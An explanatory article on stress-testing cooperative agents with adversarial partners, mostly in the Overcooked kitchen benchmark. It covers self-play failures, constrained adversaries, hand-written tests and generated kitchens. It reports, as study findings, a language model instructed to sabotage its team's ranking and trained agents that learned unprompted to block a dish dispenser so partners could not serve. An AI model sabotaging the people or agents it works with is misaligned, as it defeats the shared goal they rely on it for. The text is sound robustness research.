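# Testing cooperative agents with adversarial partners, and why the partners must be constrained

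## What is an adversarial partner, and why test an agent with one?

An adversarial partner is a teammate trained or chosen to make an AI agent do badly at a task they share. Testers use one to find the agent's weaknesses before its users do. The idea comes from competitive games, where an opponent that keeps beating a strong agent has usually found a real flaw. Agents are harder to test this way in cooperative games, where all players receive the same reward, because a hostile teammate can make the task fail whatever the agent does. Much of the research therefore concerns constrained adversaries, which may choose only behaviours that meet a stated condition. Papers call the agent under test the victim, the ego agent, the Cooperator or the robot; here, "tested agent" means any of these.

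### The kitchen

Many of the experiments use Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen based on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* and designed it to make coordination hard.

Two cooks move around a grid. At each timestep, each cook takes one of six actions: a step in one of four directions, a pause, or "interact", whose effect depends on the square the cook is facing (for example, taking an onion from a dispenser or putting it down on a counter). A soup needs three onions in a pot and 20 timesteps of cooking. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving counter, and both players receive 20 points. Nothing else earns points, so a score of 240 means twelve soups. Onions and dishes never run out, and a standard game lasts 400 timesteps. The cooks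 can also get in each other's way, since under the rules in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), two cooks who step towards the same square both stay where they are.

Carroll and colleagues designed the first five layouts in the table, and Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added the sixth in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*.

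| Layout | Floor plan | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | The cooks collide easily |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two halves, each better placed for different jobs | Each cook should do the jobs that are quick from its own side |
| Coordination Ring | A single loop of free squares | The cooks must travel between opposite corners without blocking each other |
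| Forced Coordination | Two halves, neither sufficient for making and serving a soup | One cook has to pass onions and dishes over a counter to the other |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter | The best play hands onions across the counter, which is not obvious |
| Multi-Strategy Counter | Counter Circuit with tomatoes as well as onions | The cooks must settle on a recipe, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish |

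In the Overcooked layouts Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, a divider completely separates the two halves of the kitchen. When the random kitchen generator in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) used these layouts as templates, the divider sometimes put everything a cook needed out of reach, and the generator had to draw a new kitchen. Versions of Overcooked also have "vastly different levels of difficulty", according to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), so a score is most informative when compared with others from the same study.

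### How agents learn to cook together

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a program plays the game repeatedly and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The program isn't shown how to make soup, though researchers often add small rewards early in training for steps such as putting an onion in a pot.

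A learning cook needs a partner, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. Training this way is called self-play. Two copies learning to work in the Coordination Ring may eventually both start walking clockwise, which stops them from bumping into each other. Walking clockwise is a convention, one of several workable ways to divide or order a shared task. Walking counterclockwise would work just as well, but the copies never need to learn that.

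V(π, μ) is the average reward that policies π and μ earn together. The self-play score of π is V(π, π), or its score with whatever teammate it trained with. Its cross-play score is V(π, μ) for some μ it did not train with. A best response to μ is any policy π that maximizes V(π, μ), though the same policy can be useless with a different partner. If the partner in the ring only walks clockwise, a best response fits in with that, and if the partner fills pots but never touches a dish, a best response plates and serves the soup.

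That is roughly what happened when Carroll and colleagues paired self-play agents with people. For any given part of the task, the agents usually expected their partner to move in only one direction, but people had no such preference. The two collided repeatedly until the person gave way. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for its human partner to deliver a soup from there while the human was filling the bottom one.

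Self-play agents can also fail with each other. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents per layout, five with a low setting for random exploration and five with a higher one. In Forced Coordination, the agents in each group of five tended to settle on one way of passing onions and worked well together, but the two groups were completely incompatible. In the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which allow more solutions, cross-play scores were very low even within a group.

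Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go, but it does badly at producing agents that cooperate with people. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two toy games. In the zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points. The human blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes a perfect teammate and picks the branch worth 8. The human blunders, and both get 1, the worst result in the game. Wrongly assuming that the other player is perfect can't take the agent below its guaranteed score in the zero-sum game, but it can hurt both players in the cooperative one. Lauffer and colleagues add that competitive self-play exposes weaknesses during training because each copy of the agent is rewarded for attacking the other's, whereas cooperative self-play rewards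 each copy for avoiding them.

Real people are slow and expensive partners, so researchers often use a human proxy, a model that stands in for a person. Carroll and colleagues kept about 16 recorded games between pairs of people for each layout and used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the action a person took in each situation. They split the recordings in two and trained one model as a practice partner for agents and another as the proxy for testing them. The clones were crude. Some walked into each other indefinitely until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck cook act at random, and they played much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit than in the other layouts. Even so, in a study with 60 people, the agent that had practised with a clone beat the self-play methods in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

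### Why the average score is a poor guide

Testers usually judge an agent by pairing it with a set of partners and averaging the reward. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, argue that this average is a poor measure of robustness, because a modest sample will often miss the failures that matter most. For example, the sample may not include a partner who stops to think for a minute or leaves the keyboard, but with enough users somebody eventually will.

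The 60 participants in the Carroll study each played five layouts with one of three agents, which comes to about 100 games per agent if the split was even. A partner behaviour that appears in one game in a thousand would be missing from all 100 games about nine times in ten. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε trials to be confident that an agent fails less often than some rate ε. In their example, a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles would need at least 100 million miles of test driving. In the same paper, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's entire training, for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall even once.

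More trials would not settle the matter, because people change their behaviour in response to the agent. Self-play agents in Cramped Room kept trying to take one particular route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it, and the participants learned to keep out of the way. A clone trained on games between two people has not learned to do this, so a score with the clone and a score with a person measure different things. Knott and colleagues argue more generally that deploying an agent changes the situations it will face, so nobody can sample from their true distribution beforehand. When they tried human trials, differences between players obscured the signal unless the sample was huge.

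Liang and colleagues note that a person paired with a poor agent may also do the work alone, which narrows the gap in score between good and bad agents, so they collected participants' ratings of each agent. They also warn that an agent trained with a human proxy can exploit the proxy's quirks at test time and earn a score it would never get with a person.

An appendix to the Carroll study reports that in a large number of games, the participants made no real attempt to cook. They watched the agent and got in its way, and the researchers guessed that they were trying to find out where it would break. The main analysis excludes these games (41 across the three agents). That is reasonable for a study of cooperation, but these are exactly the partners a robustness test should include. When the games are included, the clone-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent is no longer statistically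 significant (p = .06, against p = .01 without them).

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

If random trials seldom produce a failure, a tester can search for one. Uesato and colleagues did this without a partner, by choosing the starting conditions, such as the humanoid's initial pose or the shape of the track for a simulated racing car. Rare failures give a search almost nothing to learn from, so the researchers trained a predictor of failure on data from earlier in the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. The search then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent on the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

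For the median agent, the search took 33 episodes to find a fall by the humanoid, while random testing took about 110,000. Finding a crash by the racing car took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000. The method assumes that the early agents failed in ways related to how the finished agent fails, so it could miss a failure that appeared only late in training.

A search of this kind shows that a failure exists but doesn't measure how common it is. Uesato and colleagues estimated the failure rate separately, by sampling dangerous conditions more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to produce an estimate that was within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time.

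A few months later, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, let the search control another player. They used zero-sum games between simulated robots, such as one in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play, and its policy stayed fixed while the adversary trained. The adversary could therefore treat the runner as part of the environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 percent as many as the robots it attacked.

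The adversarial blocker won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker, even though it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1 percent of the time, so strange behavior alone does not explain the adversary's wins.

The researchers then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99 percent of its games against the same adversary. For anyone designing a test, this is the paper's most useful result, because it shows that the failure was avoidable. The way to the line was open, and the runner lost because of something in its own policy. Blinding the runner did not help in general, since a normal blocker beat the blinded runner 78 percent of the time.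 Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 percent. A second search found a new adversary that beat the retrained runner, but it had to trip the runner physically.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately avoided cooperative games. They wrote that in a collaborative task such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, so an attack can succeed even when the policy has no flaw.

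A search for a cooperative agent's failures should therefore find ones the agent could have avoided, with partners it might meet. One example is an agent in the Coordination Ring that jams against anyone walking counterclockwise, since it could have turned round and people do walk that way. Lauffer and colleagues similarly want the adversary to teach the agent "something actionable". A partner that stands at the serving counter all game teaches nothing, because no teammate could score with it. A partner might also leave the team able to make soup but behave unlike anyone who will ever use the system, which meets only the first requirement. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, therefore want an adversary that finds weaknesses while still simulating a realistic cooperative partner. Nobody had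 to impose this requirement in the robot contests, because an opponent has every reason to do whatever wins, including lying on the floor, whereas a teammate who shares the score loses points when it makes the agent fail.

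## Why does an unrestricted adversary reveal nothing when the reward is shared?

In Overcooked, a partner who stands in front of the serving counter for the whole game keeps the team's score at zero, however well the tested agent cooks. Knott and colleagues gave this example to explain why they did not use an adversarial partner to search for failures, writing that arbitrary control over the partner's behaviour is "far too strong".

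An unrestricted adversary looks for the partner μ that minimizes V(π, μ), the team's average reward, for the tested agent π. Call that minimum the agent's worst-case score. Players never lose points in Overcooked, so this score can't be below zero. Let μ₀ be a partner that reaches the serving counter before the first soup is ready and stays there. In any layout where one cook can block all access to the counter, V(π, μ₀) = 0 for every π, so the best possible agent and an agent that never moves both have a worst-case score of zero.

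The adversary also skips partners that would have been informative. Suppose a person stops to think and blocks the counter for 50 timesteps. A good agent might start another soup, while a poor one might keep walking into the person, so this partner would help tell them apart. But blocking the counter for all 400 timesteps always lowers the team's score at least as much, so an adversary that only minimizes the score will do that instead.

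Restricting the adversary creates a different problem. Knott and colleagues argued that an unconstrained model of a human partner could often prevent any reward, while a constrained one "may not generalize to real humans". A restriction can exclude things people do, such as getting in the agent's way to see where it breaks, as some participants did in the Carroll study. It can also allow partners unlike any person. Knott and colleagues saw no clear way to design a suitable adversary, and concluded that an agent's training partners should themselves be models of people.

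### A game with one ruinous move

Lauffer and colleagues reduce the problem to a single-move game. The tested agent picks a row, its partner picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the agent plays A with probability p and B otherwise. Its average reward is p if the partner plays C, 1 − p if the partner plays D, and −1 if the partner plays E. Since p and 1 − p are never negative, the adversary plays E whatever the agent does, and every agent scores −1.

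This hides a real difference between agents. One that always plays A has a weakness, because it gets 0 with a partner who plays D when it could have had 1 by switching to B. An agent that plays A and B equally often gets 0.5 on average with either C or D. A tester would want to know about this, but both agents have a worst-case score of −1. (The remedy Lauffer and colleagues propose, which a later section describes, rules out E because it is never a partner's best move.)

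The agent can't learn anything from E either. Reinforcement learning shifts p in whichever direction raises the reward. With a partner who plays C, the reward rises with p, so the agent moves towards A. With a partner who plays D, it moves towards B. With E, the reward is −1 at every value of p, so changing p can't raise it.

By the rules of the original game, the adversary also loses a point when it plays E. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, which they define as acting against one's own incentive in the underlying game. Their definition is broader than the one used here, where sabotage means making success impossible for any teammate.

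In a zero-sum game, whatever hurts the agent most is also the adversary's best play. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, an agent that always plays rock has a worst-case score of −1, because the adversary will play paper. An agent that plays the three moves with equal probability has a worst-case score of 0. The test ranks the two agents correctly, and the first agent can learn from the attack to play scissors. When Lauffer and colleagues trained an agent and an adversary together on this game, the two kept cycling through the moves without reaching a solution, but the agent always had something to respond to.

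A zero-sum game can also be unwinnable, and then every agent would get the same result. But that result would still come from a contest the agent really faces, whereas a partner who wanted points in a shared-reward game would never play E.

### What the tester loses and what the agent loses

Lauffer and colleagues measured the effect in STORM, a game in which two players move around a grid collecting red and green coins. Players who are near each other can interact, and the game then draws one coin at random from each collection. Both players receive 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't. The experiment used a version in which neither player can see the other's position, so they can't react to each other.

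The researchers took seven agents, each trained with a different method, and froze their policies. They then trained an unrestricted adversary against each one, as Gleave and colleagues had done with the simulated robots. The agents had scored from 0.0 to 0.98 by the end of their own training, but all seven scored 0.0 against the adversary, including two that had reached 0.98. The adversary immediately learned to collect no coins, so the agents had nothing to match. Restricted attacks on the same agents gave scores from 0.0 to 0.96, so the agents did differ in ways that a better test could detect.

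A score of 0 doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong. If the agent collects only red coins and its partner collects only green ones, they score 0, but the agent could fix that by picking up some green coins. They also score 0 when the partner collects no coins, and then the agent can do nothing to raise the score.

An unrestricted adversary that attacks an agent after training ruins the evaluation but doesn't harm the agent. The agents that scored 0.98 in training were just as good after the attack. If the agent is still learning, the attack harms the agent as well. Three of the seven STORM agents came from adversarial training methods with no safeguard against sabotage, and they scored 0.0, 0.0 and 0.13 by the end of training. The two at 0.0 also scored 0.0 against the restricted attacks, because they had never learned to play.

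Knott and colleagues predicted that in Overcooked, an adversarial partner at the serving counter would prevent training entirely. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) add in *ROTATE* that the agent may later fail with competent teammates as well. If the reward is low whatever the agent does, the agent gets little information about which behaviour a competent teammate would reward.

An adversary can cause this without controlling a partner's every move. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which studies cooperation with partners the agent has not met before, considers an adversary that only chooses which scenarios the agent trains on. If some scenarios give every agent the worst possible score, the adversary can choose those every time, and the agent learns nothing. One way to avoid this is to assume that no partner in the set guarantees the worst score, which the paper describes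 as generally realistic for cooperative tasks.

That assumption needs checking when the partners come from a training program. In the Cramped Room layout, Lauffer and colleagues tried an existing method that trains agents to score well with their own teammate and badly with everyone else. The agents scored 240 with their own teammates and 1.25 with others. Watching the games, the researchers found the agents standing in front of the dish dispenser so that their partner could not serve anything. Nobody had programmed them to do this. A set of partners built this way would look diverse, but it would give an adversary many saboteurs to choose from.

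### How much the damage depends on the task

An adversary can hold every agent at zero only if the task gives one player that much power. Wang and colleagues compared their method, ROTATE, with six others across six tasks. ROTATE trains partners that are difficult for the agent but can still succeed with some teammate. One of the other methods was plain worst-case training, which alternates between training a teammate to minimise the agent's reward and training the agent to cope.

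Five of the tasks were the original Overcooked layouts. The sixth was Level-Based Foraging, in which two players on a 7-by-7 grid try to collect three pieces of food. The researchers required both players to take part in picking up each piece. They tested each finished agent with 9 to 13 unfamiliar, competent teammates per task. The table gives average points for Overcooked and the percentage of food collected for Level-Based Foraging.

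| Task | Worst-case training | ROTATE | Rank of worst-case training among the seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 258.6 | 251.7 | 1st |
| Cramped Room | 107.9 | 175.1 | 5th |
| Counter Circuit | 64.6 | 83.2 | 5th |
| Coordination Ring | 77.9 | 115.5 | 6th |
| Forced Coordination | 36.3 | 107.0 | 7th |
| Level-Based Foraging | 19.0% | 89.5% | 7th |

In Asymmetric Advantages, each half of the kitchen has everything needed to make and serve soup, and the partner can't cross the divider. Wang and colleagues inspected the trained policies and found that the hostile teammate could not push the agent's reward to zero or stop it from learning to cook alone. Because the agent hardly needed its partners, it did well with most of them.

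In Forced Coordination, a partner can guarantee a score of zero by standing still, without blocking anything. The same is true in Level-Based Foraging, where a partner can stay away from the food. The other three Overcooked layouts fall in between, which makes sense because a cook there can do the whole job alone, but only if the partner leaves room.

The agent's score in Forced Coordination was poor but not zero. One likely reason is that all the methods trained with small extra rewards for intermediate steps, so the agent could learn parts of the job even when no soup was served.

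Where cooperation is essential, worst-case training also failed at its intended purpose of protecting an agent from its worst partner. Wang and colleagues took each agent's score with the test teammate it did worst with, and divided it by an estimate of the most that teammate could earn with anyone. Worst-case training reached 0.16 in Forced Coordination and 0.15 in Level-Based Foraging, the lowest of all seven methods, while ROTATE reached 0.47 and 0.79. In Asymmetric Advantages, worst-case training had the highest figure, 0.64. Results were similar with human proxies, measured as a fraction of what the proxy scores with a copy of itself. Worst-case training and ROTATE were about level in Asymmetric Advantages (0.73 and 0.70) but far apart in Forced Coordination (0.25 and 0.61).

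Learning to work alone has a drawback even in Asymmetric Advantages, because the best teams there still divide the work, with one cook filling the pots and the other delivering the soup. The agent from worst-case training did well with teammates that kept to a fixed role and with somewhat hostile ones, but it was weaker with the cooperative teammates that had learned to share the work.

Another of Lauffer and colleagues' matrix games shows why an adversary can be informative and still be the wrong partner to prepare for. The agent again chooses between two rows. The first column pays 0.9 if the agent picks the first row and 0 otherwise, the second pays 0.9 for the second row and 0 otherwise, and the third pays 1 for either row. No column gives every agent 0, so the worst-case score distinguishes between agents. An agent that always picks the same row scores 0 in the worst case, while one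 that mixes the rows equally scores 0.45. But a partner who wanted points would always choose the third column, and either agent would then score 1. The adversary never chooses that column and instead switches between the first two, so the agent learns to guard against a teammate who is throwing away reward.

A larger team can also limit how much damage one player does. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models had to agree on a ranking of items in two survival exercises, NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea. The researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The results barely suffered at any team size. The researchers suspect that group discussion weakens any view far from the rest, which would also explain why the same teams made poor use of their experts. This saboteur was following an instruction and had not been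 trained against the team, so the experiment does not show how much damage the most effective saboteur could do. It also had to persuade the others to adopt a bad answer, which a cook at the serving counter doesn't have to do.

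## Can testers do without an adversarial partner?

Testers can look for an agent's weaknesses without training a hostile partner. They can write difficult situations by hand, as Knott and colleagues did in 2021 after rejecting an adversarial partner, or they can keep an ordinary partner and have a program search for difficult kitchens. With either method, they can check that the task is still possible. But hand-written tests cover only what their writers thought of, and a kitchen search is limited by the quality of its simulated partner.

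### Writing the tests by hand

Programmers often check software with unit tests, each pairing an unusual input with the output the program should give. Knott and colleagues wrote such tests for Overcooked agents.

The researchers first listed situations that might confuse an agent, such as a cooked soup left on a counter or a partner who has just started learning the game. They turned each one into a specific moment in a specific kitchen, where anyone could see what the agent should do, and set a time limit for doing it. Then they made several versions of each, with small changes to where the cooks stand and what lies on the counters. These details should not matter, but they can change a trained agent's behaviour a good deal. To find more situations, the researchers watched trained agents play and also played with them, acting in ways that people rarely would.

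The finished suite covers ten situations in three classes. Five are unusual states in which the right action is the same whoever the partner is. In one, the partner is already holding a dish and the agent is in the best position to fetch an onion for the pot, so it should fetch one. In others, the agent starts out holding the wrong object, or the counters are unusually cluttered.

Three situations involve unusual partners. In one, the partner carries a soup to the serving counter and will not go around the agent, so the agent has to move out of the way. In another, the partner blocks a dispenser, much as the saboteur blocks the serving counter, but the testers have left the needed object on a counter elsewhere, so a good agent can still succeed.

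In the last two situations, the partner either stands still or moves at random, and the agent should take over its jobs. To recognise such a partner, the agent has to remember what its partner has been doing, because at any single moment a cook whose player has left the keyboard looks the same as one who is about to move.

Knott and colleagues dropped any situation without a clear right answer. If the partner in the first example were empty-handed, the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on what the partner preferred to do. The researchers found such cases fairly rare and suggested that future tests could accept any of several reasonable actions. Still, dropping these cases removes some of the situations where conventions matter most.

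### What the tests showed in 2021

To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers ran them on a planner they had programmed by hand. At each timestep, the planner lists the jobs that need doing, chooses one and picks a move towards it. With its most capable settings, it passed 86 percent of the tests on unusual states, 95 percent of those on unusual partners and 75 percent of those meant to require memory.

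The last figure is a problem for the suite because the planner has almost no memory. It can detect that it has been stuck for a while, but it keeps no record of how its partner behaves. An agent can evidently pass many of these tests without recognising its partner, perhaps by doing whatever job still needs doing.

The planner can also stand in for a person. It has settings for how often it pauses, how long it thinks after finishing a job and how readily it steps aside. Fitting these to recorded games gave a probability of about 0.6 of pausing at any timestep. The table compares the fitted planner with a behaviour clone.

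| Agent | Unusual states | Unusual partners | Partners recognisable only from memory | Average reward with validation partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner fitted to human games | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Behaviour clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The two earn nearly the same average reward, but the clone fails most of the tests. A clone learns only from the situations in the recordings, so it often has no sensible response to an unfamiliar one.

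Knott and colleagues had developed their method on the original Overcooked layouts, so they designed four new ones for the main experiment. Bottleneck has a corridor that only one cook can use at a time, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the best route for carrying things runs through the middle, where there is usually space for one cook. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach but the cooks have to find their way around them.

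The researchers trained each type of agent five times from different random starting points. The test score was the share of 50 trials the agent passed. The validation reward was its average reward with 20 partners it had not trained with (ten clones and ten planners). No trained agent scored above 65 percent on the tests.

An agent that has found one good way to earn points has little reason to explore anything else, so it may fail when a partner leads it somewhere new. Some agents failed just because there were irrelevant dishes on the counters. Starting training games from positions recorded in games between people was meant to fix this, and it raised test scores in nearly every comparison, for unusual partners as well as unusual states. But validation reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners, so someone who looked only at average reward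 would have rejected the change.

The one clear exception was Center Pots, where agents that trained with a planner became worse at handling unusual partners when their games started from recorded positions.

Validation reward is also biased. Agents trained with a mixture of 10 clones and 10 planners did about as well on the tests as agents trained with 20 clones, but earned a noticeably higher validation reward. The researchers attribute this to the validation partners being the same kind of mixture. The whole gain in validation reward came from one layout, Bottleneck.

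The experiment shows that test scores and average reward can disagree. Because the validation partners were all models, it doesn't show how these agents would do with people, or which measure better predicts that.

### Later use of the tests

In the master's thesis *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, Ruhdorfer (2023) adapted the suite to two other kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and the cramped Many Orders, which has onions, tomatoes and several recipes. The new suite had 15 tests in 112 versions. The table gives the percentage passed by an agent that moves at random, an ordinary self-play agent and the best agent in each class. The best agents had all trained with a varied set of partners.

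| Kitchen and class of test | Random agent | Self-play agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages: unusual states | 0 | 26.7 | 60.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages: unusual partners | 0 | 35.3 | 81.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages: memory | 0 | 34.0 | 83.8 |
| Many Orders: unusual states | 0 | 10.8 | 53.2 |
| Many Orders: unusual partners | 53.3 | 57.0 | 84.2 |
| Many Orders: memory | 0 | 39.9 | 73.8 |

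Several of these scores are well above the 2021 maximum of 65 percent, but they are not strictly comparable because the kitchens and tests differ. Unusual states remained the hardest class.

The scores need to be read with caution, because the random agent scored 53.3 percent in Many Orders. In that class, the self-play agent's 57 percent is hardly better than chance, and some trained agents scored below the random one. In the original suite, two of the three situations in this class only require the agent to step aside or put something down, which an agent moving at random may do by luck before time runs out. That may explain the score, though the random agent passed none of the equivalent tests in Asymmetric Advantages.

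The tests did detect differences that self-play scores missed. Ruhdorfer took an agent published by other researchers and trained a new one by the same method, which prepares an agent for partners with strong habits. In Many Orders the two had almost identical self-play scores, 375.9 and 376.1, but the published agent passed 53.2 percent of the tests on unusual states and the new one 38.3 percent. The pass rates were a poor guide to how much the agents' scores could differ with other partners. When Ruhdorfer paired them with 20 versions of Knott's planner, the published agent averaged 333.4 points and the new one only 116.4.

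Another of Ruhdorfer's checks used a scripted partner that only puts onions in pots. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent averaged 0.6 points with this partner. The agent had learned to put onions in pots and leave serving to the other cook, so the soups were never served. The published agent scored 352.5 with the same partner, so the failure was avoidable. The 2021 list has no partner who sticks to one job, although the one who stands still is similar. Knott and colleagues say that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust, and they expected testers to keep adding cases.

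Hand-written tests are also used on language models. *LLM-Coordination* (2023), inspired by the Knott suite, presented models with 66 hand-picked situations as written questions, three per situation. Overcooked supplied 25 of the situations, the card game Hanabi 28, and two other cooperative games 13. One type of question describes the current state of the game and asks for the best next action. The researchers also discarded anything ambiguous, as in the Knott suite.

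### Searching for difficult kitchens

Knott and colleagues trained each agent for a single kitchen and suggested that real robustness would require variety in the layouts as well. In the same year, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues published a way to generate kitchens automatically and search for those that make a team behave in unusual ways (*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, 2021).

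A program that designs kitchens can spoil a test as easily as a partner can, for instance by leaving out the pot. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which introduced the PAIRED training method, had already warned that designing environments purely to hurt an agent often produces unsolvable ones. To avoid this, Fontaine and colleagues repaired every kitchen before using it.

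Their kitchens had 15 by 10 squares, each holding one of eight things: a counter, empty floor, a pot, an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser, a serving point, the robot or the human. That allows about 2.9 × 10^135 arrangements, nearly all of them useless. To get plausible designs, the researchers copied 77 levels from the commercial Overcooked games, added mirror images to make 308, and trained a generative adversarial network on them. In such a network, one neural network learns to produce examples that a second can't distinguish from the originals. The trained generator turned any list of 32 numbers into a kitchen.

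Most of these kitchens looked right but didn't work. Some had no pot, and in others a cook couldn't reach the stove. A second program then looked for the cheapest set of changes that would satisfy a list of rules. Moving an object cost 1 point per square and removing it cost 20, so the program preferred to move things. The rules required:

- exactly one robot and one human, inside a closed border
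- one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving points, and no more than six of these in total
- a clear path from the human to every empty square, every piece of equipment and the robot.

To enforce the last rule, the program treated the human as a source of water. Each place the human had to reach needed one unit of water, which could flow across open floor but not through counters or equipment. If every place received its unit, the human could walk to all of them.

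These rules are stricter than solvability requires. They exclude Forced Coordination, for example, because its divider keeps the cooks apart. They also don't fully guarantee that the robot can reach the equipment. If the free squares form a single line, the human may stand in the way, and the robot can't get past. Fontaine and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the rule was sufficient for large kitchens.

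The researchers searched for variety by sorting kitchens according to how a simulated team shared the work, measured by how many more onions, dishes and soups the robot handled than the human. Each possible division of work had a slot in an archive. The program generated a kitchen, repaired it, simulated a game of up to 100 timesteps with two soups to deliver, and found the slot that matched the result. The new kitchen went into the slot if it was empty or held a kitchen where the team had done worse. The program then shifted its sampling towards kinds of kitchen that had improved the archive. In a related search, which sorted kitchens by how smoothly the team moved, 10,000 simulations filled 624 slots, compared with 563 when the program sampled kitchens at random.

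### Looking for failures with a fixed partner

Fontaine and colleagues then reversed the goal and searched for kitchens where the team did badly. The robot watched a simulated human's movements, guessed which job the human was doing and planned around that guess. The simulated human followed simple rules, always choosing the most urgent job and ignoring the robot.

Searching for the lowest score would have turned up kitchens where everything is far apart, which says nothing about the robot. So the researchers ran each kitchen twice, once with the normal robot and once with a robot that was told which job the human was doing. The search looked for the largest value of

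score with the informed robot − score with the guessing robot.

Long distances slow both robots, so they add little to the difference between their scores. A large difference means the robot lost points because it had to guess. The search could choose any kitchen, however awkward, as long as better information would have helped the robot there.

Two of the resulting failures show how much depends on the partner. In the first, the simulated human picked up an onion just as the robot put the third onion into the only available pot. With nowhere to put its onion, the human followed its rules and waited at the pot, where it blocked the robot, and the team failed. The flaw was in the human's hand-written rules. The search had rediscovered the partner who blocks the kitchen, although no one had trained a partner to do so.

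In the second, the two cooks met in a narrow corridor and got stuck. As in the Carroll study, stuck cooks moved at random, and the human happened to step back towards the onion dispenser. The robot took this as a sign that the human wanted an onion and stayed where it was, though the human needed to get past to fetch a dish. This is a weakness in how the robot interprets movement, but it took a random step added by the simulator to expose it.

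The researchers also checked how much the results depended on the simulated human's exact behaviour by making it act at random some of the time and measuring whether the kitchens kept their places in the archive. In the archive of failures, the correlation between old and new positions for the difference in soups delivered was 0.76 with no added randomness, 0.50 when the human acted at random one time in ten, and 0.11 when it did so half the time. So the kitchens remained somewhat informative about a slightly different partner, but not about a very different one.

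Fontaine and colleagues then had 27 people play with the guessing robot in 12 of the generated kitchens. They chose three kitchens where the simulated team had shared the work evenly, three where it had shared the work unevenly, three where it had moved smoothly, and three where it had not. Much of the simulated pattern also appeared with people. In the kitchens chosen for uneven work, the human and robot differed significantly more in onions carried (p < .001) and soups delivered (p = .01), but not in dishes. In the kitchens chosen for smooth movement, both players were active at the same time for more of the game (p < .001).

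However, the simulation overestimated jams. People did not spend significantly more time stuck in the kitchens chosen for poor teamwork, because they quickly gave way to the robot. The simulated human ignores the robot, so it cannot give way. A search with that partner will therefore find traffic jams that a person would quickly clear, and it will miss any failure that begins with something the simulated human never does.

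### When the kitchens and the partners are both new

Later researchers used generated kitchens mainly to train agents and to test whether their skills carry over to new layouts. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which agents train in generated kitchens and are then tested on the five original layouts, which they have not seen. Unlike Fontaine and colleagues, Ruhdorfer and colleagues didn't check whether the training kitchens were solvable, leaving that to the training method. About a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to solve, and many others needed long, inefficient sequences of actions.

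The best agent, trained with a version of PAIRED, averaged only 13.12 points in the original layouts, less than one soup per game. An agent with the same type of neural network trained in those layouts averaged 216.76. The best agent delivered at least two soups in only 14.6 percent of games, and agents trained with the other methods almost never did. When it played with unfamiliar partners in these kitchens, it often did only slightly better than an agent that moved at random. Impossible kitchens can't fully explain the low scores, since most of the random kitchens were solvable. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found that the training methods drifted towards simple, open kitchens, which gave the agents little practice at working around another cook.

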